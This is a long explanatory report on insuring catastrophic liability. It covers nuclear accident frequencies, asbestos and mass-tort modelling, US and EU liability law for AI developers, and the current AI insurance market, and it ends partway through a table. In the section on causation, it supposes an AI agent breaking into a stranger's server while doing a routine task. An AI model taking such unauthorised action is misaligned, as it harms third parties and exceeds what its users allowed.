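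The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1982) reported between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979, or 1 in 590 to 1 in 220. This agrees well with 1 in 400, but Three Mile Island contributed to both figures. The other main contributors to the Commission's range were a fire at the Browns Ferry plant and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco.

According to a letter from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1983), the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, thought the estimate was thirty times too high. INPO took account of repairs made since the incidents, which is reasonable for predicting future accidents. But it also counted reactor-years up to 1982 without including the near misses after 1979, which makes the rate look too low.

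Taylor found that the risk had fallen substantially since the 1970s, but warned that its absolute level remained very uncertain. From 1984 to 1990, the estimated chances added up to no more than about 0.022 a year across roughly 100 reactors, or about 1 in 4,500 per reactor per year. This is closer to the engineers' figure than to the insurers'. US power reactors have now operated for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. At a rate of 1 in 400, at least ten would be expected.

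The insurers' figure may have been about right for the reactors of the 1970s, but current premiums imply a similar frequency. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million in 2025 for $500 million of cover. If expenses still take 30% of the premium, this implies one total loss in about 650 years of cover. The pool returns some premiums years later if claims are low, so the real price is lower. But a premium can be high enough to keep an insurer solvent without being a good estimate of how often accidents happen.

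### Inspections and premium surcharges

Insurers have done more to distinguish between plants. In 1981 liability premiums ranged from $273,000 to $750,000 per reactor, depending mainly on the reactor's size and on the population and property value nearby. Operators can do little about these factors. But American Nuclear Insurers also inspects each site and calculates an engineering rating factor, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. Trout cites evidence that these ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with a usually private INPO safety index.

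This suggests that inspectors can tell better-run plants from worse ones, but not that the surcharges make plants safer. Taylor lists many other reasons for the improvement after 1979, including better control rooms, realistic training simulators, and INPO's plant evaluations. New rules on the backup system that supplies cooling water to the steam generators made it 5 to 100 times more reliable. The staff could not separate the effects of regulators, INPO and individual utilities.

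The second layer may give owners a stronger incentive than the surcharges do. A 20% surcharge on a $1.1 million premium would cost $220,000 a year, while an accident at someone else's plant could cost an owner $158 million for each reactor it owns. Owners therefore have good reason to care how their competitors run their plants. They also share the cost of accidents through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which provides the $1.06 billion of property insurance that each site must carry for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. This mutual is a possible model for AI developers.

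### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics argue that the cap lets reactor owners leave part of the cost of a severe accident to victims or taxpayers. Reitze and Rowe (1987) concluded that the Act gave only an illusion of coverage. They wanted utilities to set up their own compensation fund if insurers would not provide enough coverage. Wood doubted Congress's assumption that owners would be equally careful regardless of how much liability they faced.

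The size of this subsidy depends on how often very severe accidents happen, which nobody can estimate well. Suppose such an accident would cost $50 billion more than the cap. If it happens once in a million reactor-years, the cap saves an owner $50,000 per reactor each year. If it happens once in 10,000 reactor-years, the cap saves $5 million, several times the current premium.

Defenders of the Act can reply that even under unlimited liability, a utility could not pay more than it is worth. Some of the apparent subsidy would therefore exist without the Act. Compensation can also be faster when insurance is already in place. At Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs reached about $71 million, well within the first layer, then $140 million, so the accident did not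 test the second layer or Congress's promise.

This is a good argument against abolishing the cap, but not against raising it. Wood accepted that a company's assets limit what it can pay but still thought $560 million was too low. The current total of about $16 billion is more than double the 1957 cap, adjusted for inflation.

### Limits of the precedent

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI developers, but nuclear insurers have several advantages that an AI insurer would lack. They can inspect a fixed plant, and its design changes so little over decades that old data on pumps and generators remain useful. By contrast, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months.

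Nuclear insurers also work alongside a regulator that licenses every plant, requires operators to report incidents and can order expensive changes. The estimates based on near misses required those reports. Even with this information, engineers' estimates of the chance of core damage differed by a factor of thirty.

Insurers have never taken on most of the catastrophic risk. The $500 million they provide is about 3% of the money available under the Act. It is also less in real terms than the $60 million they offered in 1957, which would be worth roughly $690 million today. The worst accident in the Reactor Safety Study would cause about $80 billion of property damage at current prices, of which the insurance pool would pay less than 1%.

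## Asbestos and other mass claims: modelling what courts will decide

US law sets in advance whose insurance pays for a reactor accident and how much money is available. Few other industries have such a law. When a product harms people, the cost to insurers depends on whom the victims sue, what they can prove, which state's law applies and what a jury awards years later. Liability is harder to model than damage because modellers can't rerun a lawsuit to see how its outcome varies, the way an engineer can repeatedly test how a roof fails in a given wind.

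Insurers call most liability cover casualty insurance. *Casualty Catastrophe Analytics* (D'Arcy, 2017) uses the term "casualty catastrophe" for an event that costs such policies at least $100 million. The event can be sudden, like the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, or unfold over decades. The consultancy Towers Watson listed about 300 casualty catastrophes from a 50-year period, with total losses of almost $550 billion. The data are poor because companies settle most cases out of court and often keep the amounts secret.

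New mass claims keep emerging. In 2025 Carrier Management listed litigation that could cost insurers tens of billions of dollars, including cases over opioids, the weedkiller glyphosate, the industrial chemicals known as PFAS, and social media.

### Which policy pays

An occurrence policy pays for harm that happens during the policy year, no matter when the victim claims. A claims-made policy pays for claims made during the policy year, usually only if the harm happened after an agreed date. Suppose a factory exposes a worker to toxic dust in 1970, and the worker falls ill and sues in 2010. Under an occurrence policy, the 1970 insurer may have to pay, out of a premium it set 40 years earlier. Under a claims-made policy, the 2010 insurer pays, and it could have raised the price or excluded the dust once the danger was known.

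Long-tail claims arrive or settle many years after the insurer sold the policy. Claims-made policies are easier to price because they shorten the tail, but they leave more of the risk with the customer. For example, a factory sued in 2010 has no cover under such a policy if its insurer withdrew in 2009.

Aggregation clauses decide whether many claims count as one event. Take a policy that pays $20 million excess of $1 million for each event, with no limit on the yearly total:

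| Claims | Insurer pays if each is a separate event | Insurer pays if all are one event |
|---|---|---|
| 500 claims of $100,000 | Nothing | $20m |
| 500 claims of $3m | $1bn | $20m |

Either side can therefore gain from counting the claims together. Trout and colleagues advise insurers of AI agents to consider stating in the policy which common factors make separate claims count as one event.

### Asbestos

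The first medical warnings about asbestos came long before the lawsuits. Praedicat's *Why Science Matters to Casualty Actuaries* (2016) dates an article on the hazards of the dust to 1924, a British report to 1930 and a suggested link with cancer to 1935. Manufacturers nevertheless used asbestos in hundreds of industries until the 1970s and 1980s. An insulation worker sued in 1969, and a US court eventually held several manufacturers liable.

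Maynard and Wilkinson (*Stochastic modelling of liability accumulation risk*, 2017) note that asbestos disease can appear up to 50 years after exposure. By 2002, about 730,000 people had sued 8,400 defendants. Claims are still arriving. Alston & Bird's *Toxic (Re)Tort* reports that in May 2026 a Minnesota jury awarded $10.2 million to a couple after the 45-year-old husband developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos.

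Some judges also decided that a single illness could trigger every policy in force from the first exposure until the disease appeared, a change that no medical forecast would have included. If a worker fell ill 30 years after first exposure, an employer with a $1 million policy each year might have up to $30 million of cover instead of $1 million.

Estimates of insurers' asbestos losses kept growing. Towers Watson's list put them at $71 billion. The rating agency AM Best later estimated $85 billion, then raised its figure to $100 billion in 2016, more than four decades after the first major ruling. A 2005 estimate put the total cost of the litigation, including what insurers did not pay, at $250 billion, about half of which went on legal expenses.

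American claims over asbestos, pollution and health endangered Lloyd's itself. According to Verisk's *Why Lloyd's Underwriters Need to Consider Casualty Disaster Scenarios*, they were a greater challenge than Hurricane Andrew and other sudden disasters, which never threatened the market's existence. Most of the market's capital came from wealthy individuals who had pledged everything they owned. They lost about £8 billion on business from 1988 to 1992, though storms and other disasters caused part of the loss. In 1996 Lloyd's moved its pre-1993 liabilities into a separate company, Equitas.

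### The liability crisis of the 1980s

In 1985 and 1986, liability insurance became very expensive or unavailable for many American towns, day-care centres and manufacturers. Total US premiums for general liability roughly tripled between 1984 and 1986. Insurers also cut coverage limits, excluded most pollution claims and introduced a claims-made version of their standard policy.

Economists and lawyers still disagree about why prices jumped. George Priest, a law professor at Yale, argued that judges had expanded companies' liability so far that premiums were no longer worthwhile for safer customers, who left and made the remaining group costlier to insure. But the courts had been expanding liability for two decades, so this doesn't easily explain why the jump was so sudden.

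Falling interest rates fit the timing better. Insurers invest premiums until they pay claims, so high rates in the early 1980s had allowed them to charge less. To pay $100 in eight years, an insurer needs about $40 today if it earns 12% a year, but $54 if it earns 8%. Long-term US rates fell by about that much between 1984 and 1986. That fall would justify a price increase of about a third, far less than many customers faced.

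The economist Ralph Winter emphasised capital instead. Insurers had lost money on old policies, and raising new capital was slow and expensive, so they sold less cover at higher prices. This helps explain why the shortage of cover eased within a few years. Several state attorneys general sued insurers and reinsurers, alleging a conspiracy to restrict cover, but a conspiracy would not by itself explain the earlier losses. Most plausibly, growing liability made past policies unprofitable, and a shortage of capital made the correction abrupt. A better model might have reduced the underpricing, but insurers could still have run short of capital.

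### From harm to liability

A property model can go straight from damage to the terms of the policy. A liability model needs another step, because an insurer pays for harm only if its customer is legally responsible. (It may also pay to settle a claim that could have failed in court.) The expected loss is therefore:

Expected yearly liability = rate of harm × chance that liability is established × collectable award

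The last term is the average award when the victim wins, limited to what the defendant and its insurers can pay.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 manufacturers. Each has a 1% yearly chance of causing a serious injury, and at present the victim wins 20% of the time. A supreme court then decides that victims no longer have to prove that the manufacturer was careless:

| | Before the ruling | After the ruling |
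|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of harm per policy | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that liability is established | 20% | 60% |
| Average collectable award | $10m | $10m |
| Expected loss per policy | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected loss on 1,000 policies | $20m | $60m |

The products are no more dangerous than before, but every premium is now a third of what it should be. Under occurrence policies, the ruling can also raise the insurer's costs for past years. If injuries from the previous 20 years are still unresolved, the expected bill for them rises from $400 million to $1.2 billion, and the insurer cannot charge more for policies it has already sold.

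Selling more policies gives little protection against a legal change, because the change is a common cause of loss across policies, like the contaminated fuel that disables every generator at a reactor. Suppose the insurer had expected a 10% chance of the ruling and priced accordingly. For new policies, the standard deviation of the yearly loss would be 82% of the expected loss with 1,000 policies and 54% with 10,000, and it would never fall below 50%, however many policies the insurer sold. If the chance of liability were known to be 24%, which gives the same average loss, the standard deviation would fall from 65% with 1,000 policies to 20% with 10,000.

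Courts can also change what policies cover. Insurers had tried to limit pollution cover to "sudden and accidental" releases. In 1993 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that such wording also covered gradual pollution, as long as the policyholder had not intended it. D'Arcy cites an estimate of $42 billion for insurers' total losses from environmental liability.

Liability rules also affect discounts for safety. If manufacturers must pay for harm however careful they were, a precaution that halves the chance of harm halves the expected loss. Where victims have to prove carelessness, the same precaution may also reduce their chance of winning, say from 20% to 5%. The expected loss then falls from $20,000 to $2,500, which justifies a discount of 87.5% instead of 50%. An insurer of AI developers would need to know which rule applies, which courts are still deciding.

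The formula has two weaknesses. First, defendants have legal costs even when they win. If every dispute costs $1 million to defend, the expected loss before the ruling is $30,000 per policy, not $20,000. Second, people can sue over harm that did not happen. More than 400,000 people joined lawsuits over silicone breast implants, and in 1994 the main manufacturers agreed to pay over $3 billion. Later research found no significant safety problem. The first term therefore has to include alleged as well as real harm.

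### Predicting lawsuits from scientific papers

The Los Angeles firm Praedicat looks for substances that scientists are beginning to suspect. Its model works roughly like this:

1. Software searches peer-reviewed journals for research on whether a substance injures people. More than 100,000 substances are in commercial use in the United States. Scientists study about 10,000 of them, and Praedicat selects 200 to 300 that might do the most harm to the most people.
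2. Statistical models estimate the chance that scientists will come to agree that the substance causes a particular injury, as Insurance Journal (2015) reported.
3. Analysts and software link the substance to the companies that make or use it. By 2022 the model covered 128,000 companies, according to Sheehan (2022), in *Praedicat launches Nekomodel X for casualty cat risk*.
4. The model estimates how many people have been exposed, how many will fall ill and when, what their injuries cost, and how strong their legal case is.

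The link between science and the courts comes from *Daubert*, a 1993 US Supreme Court decision that requires judges to exclude unreliable expert testimony. A plaintiff with a slow-developing disease first has to show that the substance they blame can cause it. If the research is too weak, the case may never reach a jury. The scientific literature therefore provides evidence about the chance of liability years before there are any claims to count.

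*How Does Liability Risk Modeling Work?* (Briggs, 2018) points out that a method based on medical research may miss changes in legal doctrine or business practice. Evidence about a company's conduct can also raise the cost of claims. In Carrier Management (2022), Praedicat executives explained that the glyphosate verdicts had prompted lawyers to look for signs that other pesticide makers had hidden dangers. Their model estimated expected losses from pesticide litigation in the low billions of dollars, with extreme losses approaching $100 billion. The method is also of little use for harms such as fraud or hacking, where liability does not depend on medical research.

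### Following a product through the supply chain

Arium, a firm that Verisk later bought, based its model on how goods and services move between industries. Maynard and Wilkinson describe the model, which they built with experts' advice and data on more than 380,000 past liability events. They sorted the events into a few "shapes", or patterns of who gets sued. Each simulation picks a shape and a starting industry, uses trade data to find suppliers and customers, then draws the size of the loss and divides it among them.

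The shape affects how large the loss can become. When an oil rig explodes, the companies involved share one loss, and adding another defendant does not make it bigger. When a harmful ingredient enters many products, each product can harm more people, so losses grow with the number of companies. Asbestos followed the second pattern, and an AI model that thousands of businesses build into their services could too.

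In one invented scenario, research shows that excessive sugar is harmful and courts hold food companies liable. The simulation starts with growers of sugar beet and cane and follows trade links to food manufacturers, wholesalers, shops and restaurants, so it can include firms that nobody has sued before. But while a trade link shows that a company could become involved, it doesn't show that a court would hold it liable.

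Past events help modellers estimate how losses will be divided among companies. For faulty finished products, manufacturers bore about 30% of losses overall but 60% to 70% in the largest events. In 96.4% of all past events, three or fewer companies bore at least 80% of the loss.

Maynard and Wilkinson acknowledge that their parameters omit joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full award from any one of the responsible companies. Suppose a court awards $300 million and assigns 70% of the blame to a supplier, 20% to a manufacturer and 10% to a shop chain. If the supplier and manufacturer are bankrupt, the chain may owe all $300 million instead of $30 million. A model that divides the blame correctly can therefore still misestimate how much can be collected from each insurer.

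Verisk has since added a simulation of court verdicts, planned for Arium's release in early 2026. Verisk's *A Pioneering Vulnerability Functions Framework for Casualty Cat Models* assumes that plaintiffs are more likely to sue large companies and that those companies pay a larger share. The evidence for this is mixed. Briggs cites two studies of injury and malpractice cases that found no evidence that rich defendants fare worse in court. Maynard and Wilkinson found that larger companies usually paid the larger losses, but this may be because those companies sold more of the harmful product.

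### Rough curves and missing tests

D'Arcy used Towers Watson's list to estimate an exceedance probability curve for the whole industry. The list's 300 events over 50 years averaged about $2 billion each, and the largest, asbestos, was $85 billion. A statistical distribution that matched those figures gave a loss of $107 billion once in 100 years and $141 billion once in 250 years.

D'Arcy calls this a rough calculation, and the far end of the curve depends heavily on asbestos. One such event in 50 years is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every nine years to one every 2,000 years. The curve is also a poor guide to any one insurer's losses. D'Arcy thinks the industry could survive a loss of that size if it were evenly spread, but expects it to fall disproportionately on certain companies.

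Maynard and Wilkinson suggest using specific scenarios for the extreme losses that determine capital, and the simulated events for ordinary pricing. Lloyd's was slow to require liability scenarios. In 2014 its 14 compulsory disaster scenarios covered only storms, earthquakes, floods and terrorism. Insurers in the market also had to report two other events, which could involve liability, but Lloyd's gave no specific guidance on them. Liability scenarios were still not compulsory in 2019.

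Other modellers use different methods. Towers Watson creates hypothetical catastrophes by recombining features of past ones, while Swiss Re estimates frequencies from factors such as the arrival of new products and people's readiness to sue. Briggs found in 2018 that outsiders could not compare the models on a common basis, and that nobody had publicly tested the theories behind Praedicat's and Swiss Re's models. Briggs proposed running the models on asbestos to see when they would have identified the danger and how large a loss they would have predicted. No such test appears to have been published since.

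In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How to Spot Emerging Risks (Really Early)*, Praedicat's Robert Reville says that the company's system already included PFAS, talc, glyphosate-based Roundup and the pesticide chlorpyrifos in 2013, before most of the litigation. This is encouraging, but four successes are weak evidence unless we know how many other substances were on the list. Praedicat's *The Golden Age of Casualty* (2015) would allow a fairer test. It reports that a trial version of the model flagged 24 sources of significant litigation risk, but not electromagnetic fields or carbon nanotubes. An independent researcher could now check whether the 24 led to more lawsuits than similar substances that the model did not flag. If they did, that would support using the model to choose customers and compare their risks, but it would not show that the model can predict changes in the law or the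 frequency of $100 billion losses.

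## What AI developers can be sued for and what insurers cover now

The cost of insuring an AI developer against lawsuits depends on rules that courts and legislatures are still working out, mainly in the United States and the European Union.

### Claims under US law

Someone harmed by an AI model can sue the developer for negligence. The victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for testing and releasing a frontier model, so a jury would have little to compare the developer's conduct with.

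US courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a disaster's economic cost is a poor guide to the liability it creates. If criminals used a model to shut down a payments network for a week, most of the shops that lost sales could probably recover nothing from the developer. People injured in a chemical plant explosion, however, could claim for their injuries in full.

Under product liability law, victims can win by showing that a product had a defective design or lacked a proper warning. Courts developed these rules for physical goods, and it is unclear how far they extend to software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue such claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of her son. The judge accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. The parties agreed to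 settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Business customers can also sue under their contracts, but these usually favour the developer. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic and other developers offer similar terms. The main exception is the indemnity for intellectual property, under which the developer promises to bear the cost if someone sues a customer for copyright infringement over a model's output.

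Some of Anthropic's indemnities have no cap, according to its October 2026 share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Suppose 1,000 customers each pay a developer $100,000 a year, and each faces a $2 million claim because of the same model. The developer would owe them at most $100 million in total under the usual limit of one year's fees, but $2 billion under an uncapped indemnity. An insurer would need to read these contracts before quoting a price.

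The limits bind only the customers who agreed to them. Anyone else injured by a model's actions can still sue the developer for the full amount, and most victims of a large disaster would have no contract with the developer. They can also sue the deployer, the business that built the model into its product. CSIS points to *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case over hiring software, as a test of what happens when the deployer is sued. A deployer that loses such a case may recover only a year's fees from the developer.

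### Causation and misuse

Victims normally have to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct. This is difficult if a model merely made an attack easier. Suppose a group would have had a 40% chance of building a working weapon on its own, and a model raises that to 60%. If the attack succeeds, the chance that the model made the difference is

(60% − 40%) ÷ 60% ≈ 33%

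That is below the 50% threshold for "probably". If the group's unaided chance had been 20%, the result would be 67%, and the victims could win. Some US courts use similar reasoning for toxic substances and ask whether exposure at least doubled the risk of disease. Others ask only whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which is easier to prove. A small change in the evidence about how much a model helped could therefore raise the developer's liability from nothing to billions of dollars.

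Misuse makes it harder for a victim to win a claim against the developer. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT blame the product's design. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that the teenager had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. The case will offer limited guidance on attacks against other people, because the user was also the victim.

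When a user deliberately harms someone else, US courts often hold only the criminal responsible, unless the crime was foreseeable. Developers have published plenty of material that victims could use to show foreseeability. For example, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its most capable models could help malicious actors pursue dangerous weapons and that its safeguards might fail. The company could answer that foreseeing a general danger is different from foreseeing a particular crime, and that it took reasonable precautions. Both arguments are plausible, and insurers have no body of past verdicts from which to estimate how often each would succeed.

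A model might also cause harm nobody asked for, as when an AI agent breaks into a stranger's server while trying to finish a routine task. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously, but they can still dispute causation. In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). How much the draft would add to existing law depends largely on whether victims would still have to prove carelessness.

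### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive binds companies only through those national laws, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for the new rules. An older model remains under the previous rules unless its developer substantially modifies it.

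A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. Several provisions would make claims against AI developers easier:

- A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the developer refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.
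- A third party's actions do not reduce the developer's liability when a defect also contributed to the harm.
- The developer of a defective model can be liable alongside the company that built it into a product, and neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the victim.

The third provision matters most for misuse. If an attacker exploits a defect in a model and causes $1 billion of covered damage, the developer may owe the full amount even though the attacker was mostly to blame. But the victim still has to prove that the model was defective, and showing that it was useful to a criminal is not enough.

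Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of personal data files. A company whose business stops after a cyber attack has to rely on other law. Developers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict it. That defence will be weaker if the developer's own safety tests had revealed the problem.

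People can generally bring claims for up to ten years after a product reaches the market, or up to 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. An insurer could therefore face claims over a model long after the developer has replaced it. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to bring negligence claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Silent cover and new exclusions

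Most existing business insurance policies do not mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this silence could lead to disputes over claims under cyber, professional liability and other policies. Dyson reports that insurers are already paying some claims for AI risks under policies that do not mention them. The head of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, told Dyson that many insurers do not realise they could be exposed to lawsuits over injuries. Testudo has a commercial interest in saying this, but insurers also failed to recognise their exposure to cyber attacks before NotPetya.

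Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI. Verisk's standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies took effect on January 1, 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions that year. It also cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests.

The exclusions vary widely. One by the insurer W. R. Berkley applies to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a delivery van injures a pedestrian and the lawsuit alleges that an AI system planned the route, the insurer could try to refuse the claim, even if the route had nothing to do with the accident. An AI developer with this exclusion would lose cover for nearly all of its business.

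Insurers do not have to use an exclusion once it is approved, however. AIG obtained the right to use one but said it had no current plans to do so. CSIS also cites a table by the Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Much of the table probably reflects the fact that different policies cover different risks, although CSIS presents it as evidence that insurers are retreating. For example, a policy for employment disputes would not pay for a patent claim whether or not AI was involved.

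### What the new policies cover

A small market offers explicit AI cover. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, catalogue its main products:

| Insurer or agency | What the policy is for | Limit or start date |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla, with Chaucer and Axis Capital | Liability for AI errors | Up to $25m since January 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Liability for AI agents, tied to an audit | Up to $50m |
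| Testudo, backed by Lloyd's insurers | Liability of mid-sized businesses | Since January 2026 |
| Munich Re aiSure | Guarantees of a model's performance | Since 2018 |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Liability of small businesses | Since March 2026 |
| Coalition | Response to deepfake fraud | Since December 2025 |

The Munich Re product shows why some AI risks are fairly easy to insure. A seller of an AI tool might promise customers that the tool will classify 95% of documents correctly, and agree to compensate them if it doesn't. Munich Re can test the tool before covering that promise, and the contract defines both the failure and the payment. CSIS gives the example of a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated itself. A developer's liability for a disaster is harder to insure because it has no measurable trigger and no natural maximum.

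Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly public material from insurers. They sorted the threats into four groups:

| Position in the market | Examples |
|---|---|
| Insurers explicitly offer cover | False answers, copyright infringement, declining accuracy |
| Older policies may cover it silently | Employees' unauthorised use of AI, attacks that run up computing bills |
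| Some insurers actively exclude it | AI-generated building designs under architects' and engineers' policies |
| Conventional insurance does not fit | Misleading claims about a company's AI, agents built in a way that exposes private data, failure of a model that many businesses use |

Leung and colleagues examined 1,430 combinations of threat and product and found that insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of them. Of those, 53% were explicit cover, 28% silent and 20% exclusions. Cover looks more widely available in these figures than in the Geneva Association's table, but the study counts a risk as covered if an insurer's marketing names it. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the contracts would probably provide much less cover. The count also gives a $25 million policy from a new agency the same weight as an exclusion that a large insurer could apply to thousands of customers.

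### Which AI risks meet the usual criteria

Insurers have long judged new risks by criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. Leung and colleagues condense them into six: losses should be accidental, possible to estimate, independent of one another and limited in size, the premium should be affordable, and the customer should not be able to cause the loss deliberately.

False answers from a chatbot meet all six criteria in the study's assessment. The failure of a model that many businesses use is accidental, but it does not meet the criteria for independence, size and affordability, and insurers can only partly estimate it. No product in the study covers the resulting build-up of claims across many insurers' customers. The favourable rating for false answers assumes that errors at different businesses are independent, which is doubtful when those businesses use the same model.

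The Geneva Association applied all nine of Berliner's original criteria to generative AI and found that it clearly failed three. CSIS's accounts of this finding all list the maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information about the customer, but they differ on whether the third criterion is the frequency of losses or their average size.

CSIS illustrates the difficulty of estimating an average loss with cases ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over wrong advice from an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The list mixes very different things. It includes $25 million that fraudsters stole from the engineering firm Arup with a deepfake, which was a crime against the company, and a $110 million defamation claim against Google, which is only what the plaintiff demanded. Insurers could price these risks separately, as they already do for theft and defamation.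 The size of a single loss is also less of an obstacle than the list suggests, because an insurer can limit how much each policy pays.

The lack of information is harder to overcome. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, surveyed 144 market participants and reported that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". Insurers often did not know whether a customer used AI in its ordinary business, and collected little information about it when selling policies. The survey is therefore useful evidence of what insurers do not know, but a poor basis for estimating how often AI causes losses.

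Counts of lawsuits don't fill the gap. CSIS cites figures showing that the cumulative number of US lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025. Lawsuits over almost any new technology would grow rapidly from such a low starting point, and the count doesn't measure how many plaintiffs win or how much they receive.

### The largest developers' own insurance

Carrier Management, citing the Financial Times, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon. Another person familiar with the policy said the amount was significantly lower, but the sources agreed that it fell far short of the potential losses from lawsuits. OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors by then, according to Semafor.

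Anthropic's position is clearer because it had to describe its risks to prospective shareholders. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also said that a disaster could be too large or too unfamiliar for all the world's insurers together to cover. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the prospectus also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

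Companies have a legal reason to include such warnings, since investors find it harder to sue over a risk the prospectus disclosed. The warnings are not estimates of how likely a disaster is, but the one about insurance is consistent with what is known of the market. Even the higher figure for OpenAI's cover is about 2% of the roughly $16 billion available after a US nuclear accident.

Insurance did not pay for all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and other copyright holders, Sellers reports, citing the prospectus. A federal judge approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). EconoFact had earlier noted that it was unclear how much Anthropic would pay directly.

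The settlement shows that a developer can quickly come to owe more than $1 billion, but it is weak evidence about the cost of a model failure because it arose from Anthropic's decision to download pirated books rather than from anything a model did. A developer can tell an insurer where its training data came from, but it cannot say as definitely what a new model might do.

Anthropic could also afford the $1.5 billion settlement, which was about 1% of the $131 billion it had on hand according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A $50 million policy would make almost no difference to such a company's solvency. Summers made a similar objection to the pandemic bonds, that the World Bank did not need to insure a loss it could easily bear. The objection does not apply to a disaster that costs $100 billion or more, especially since Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing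 power at about $800 billion.

Developers have considered putting their own money aside for lawsuits, sometimes in a captive insurer. This can provide cash when a claim arrives, but the developer still bears the loss unless the captive buys reinsurance. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity to cover AI model developers. He thinks insurers are most worried about one mistake by a developer that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

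### Why current prices say little about a disaster

Most AI policies on sale protect deployers against fairly ordinary errors, and insurers can learn to price these from claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 5% yearly chance of a $200,000 claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 50 claims a year, and between 36 and 64 in most years. Claims cost an average of $10,000 per policy each year, and the insurer will soon notice if its estimate is badly wrong.

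Now suppose the developer of the model these businesses use has a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster for which it owes $20 billion. Its average annual loss is $200 million, but the deployers' claims would probably contain no sign of this risk for decades. Those claims also come from different kinds of events. An insurer learns almost nothing from a claim over a chatbot's misquoted refund policy about the chance that someone will use the same model to attack a power grid.

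Even the price of a developer's own policy would reveal little if the limit were low. Suppose an insurer charges $1 million a year for $25 million of cover and expects to pay out half of it in claims. That is equivalent to paying the full $25 million once every 50 years. The insurer pays the same amount whether the developer owes $25 million or $25 billion, so the premium doesn't show how large the worst losses could be.

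## Building a catastrophe model for one AI developer

Current AI policies reveal little about the chance of a disaster, so an insurer would have to build its estimate from parts. Each of the five earlier cases supplies one:

| Earlier case | What it lends | Use for an AI developer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | Adversary models | Which AI models and targets attackers would choose | How many will try |
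| Pandemics | Spread models | How far an engineered disease would travel | How often someone would release one |
| Cyber attacks | Dependency maps | Which customers a faulty model would reach | What each customer uses the model for |
| Nuclear power | Fault trees and near misses | The chance that several safeguards fail together | How often each safeguard fails |
| Mass liability | The liability formula | How much of the harm the developer must pay for | How courts will rule |

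The model below combines these parts for a single developer that wants liability cover. It does not include the chance that several developers suffer related losses at once.

### The event set

In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum (2026) sort AI losses into six event families. They work for CyberCube, whose cyber model produced the highest loss estimates in Guy Carpenter's comparison.

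| Event family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
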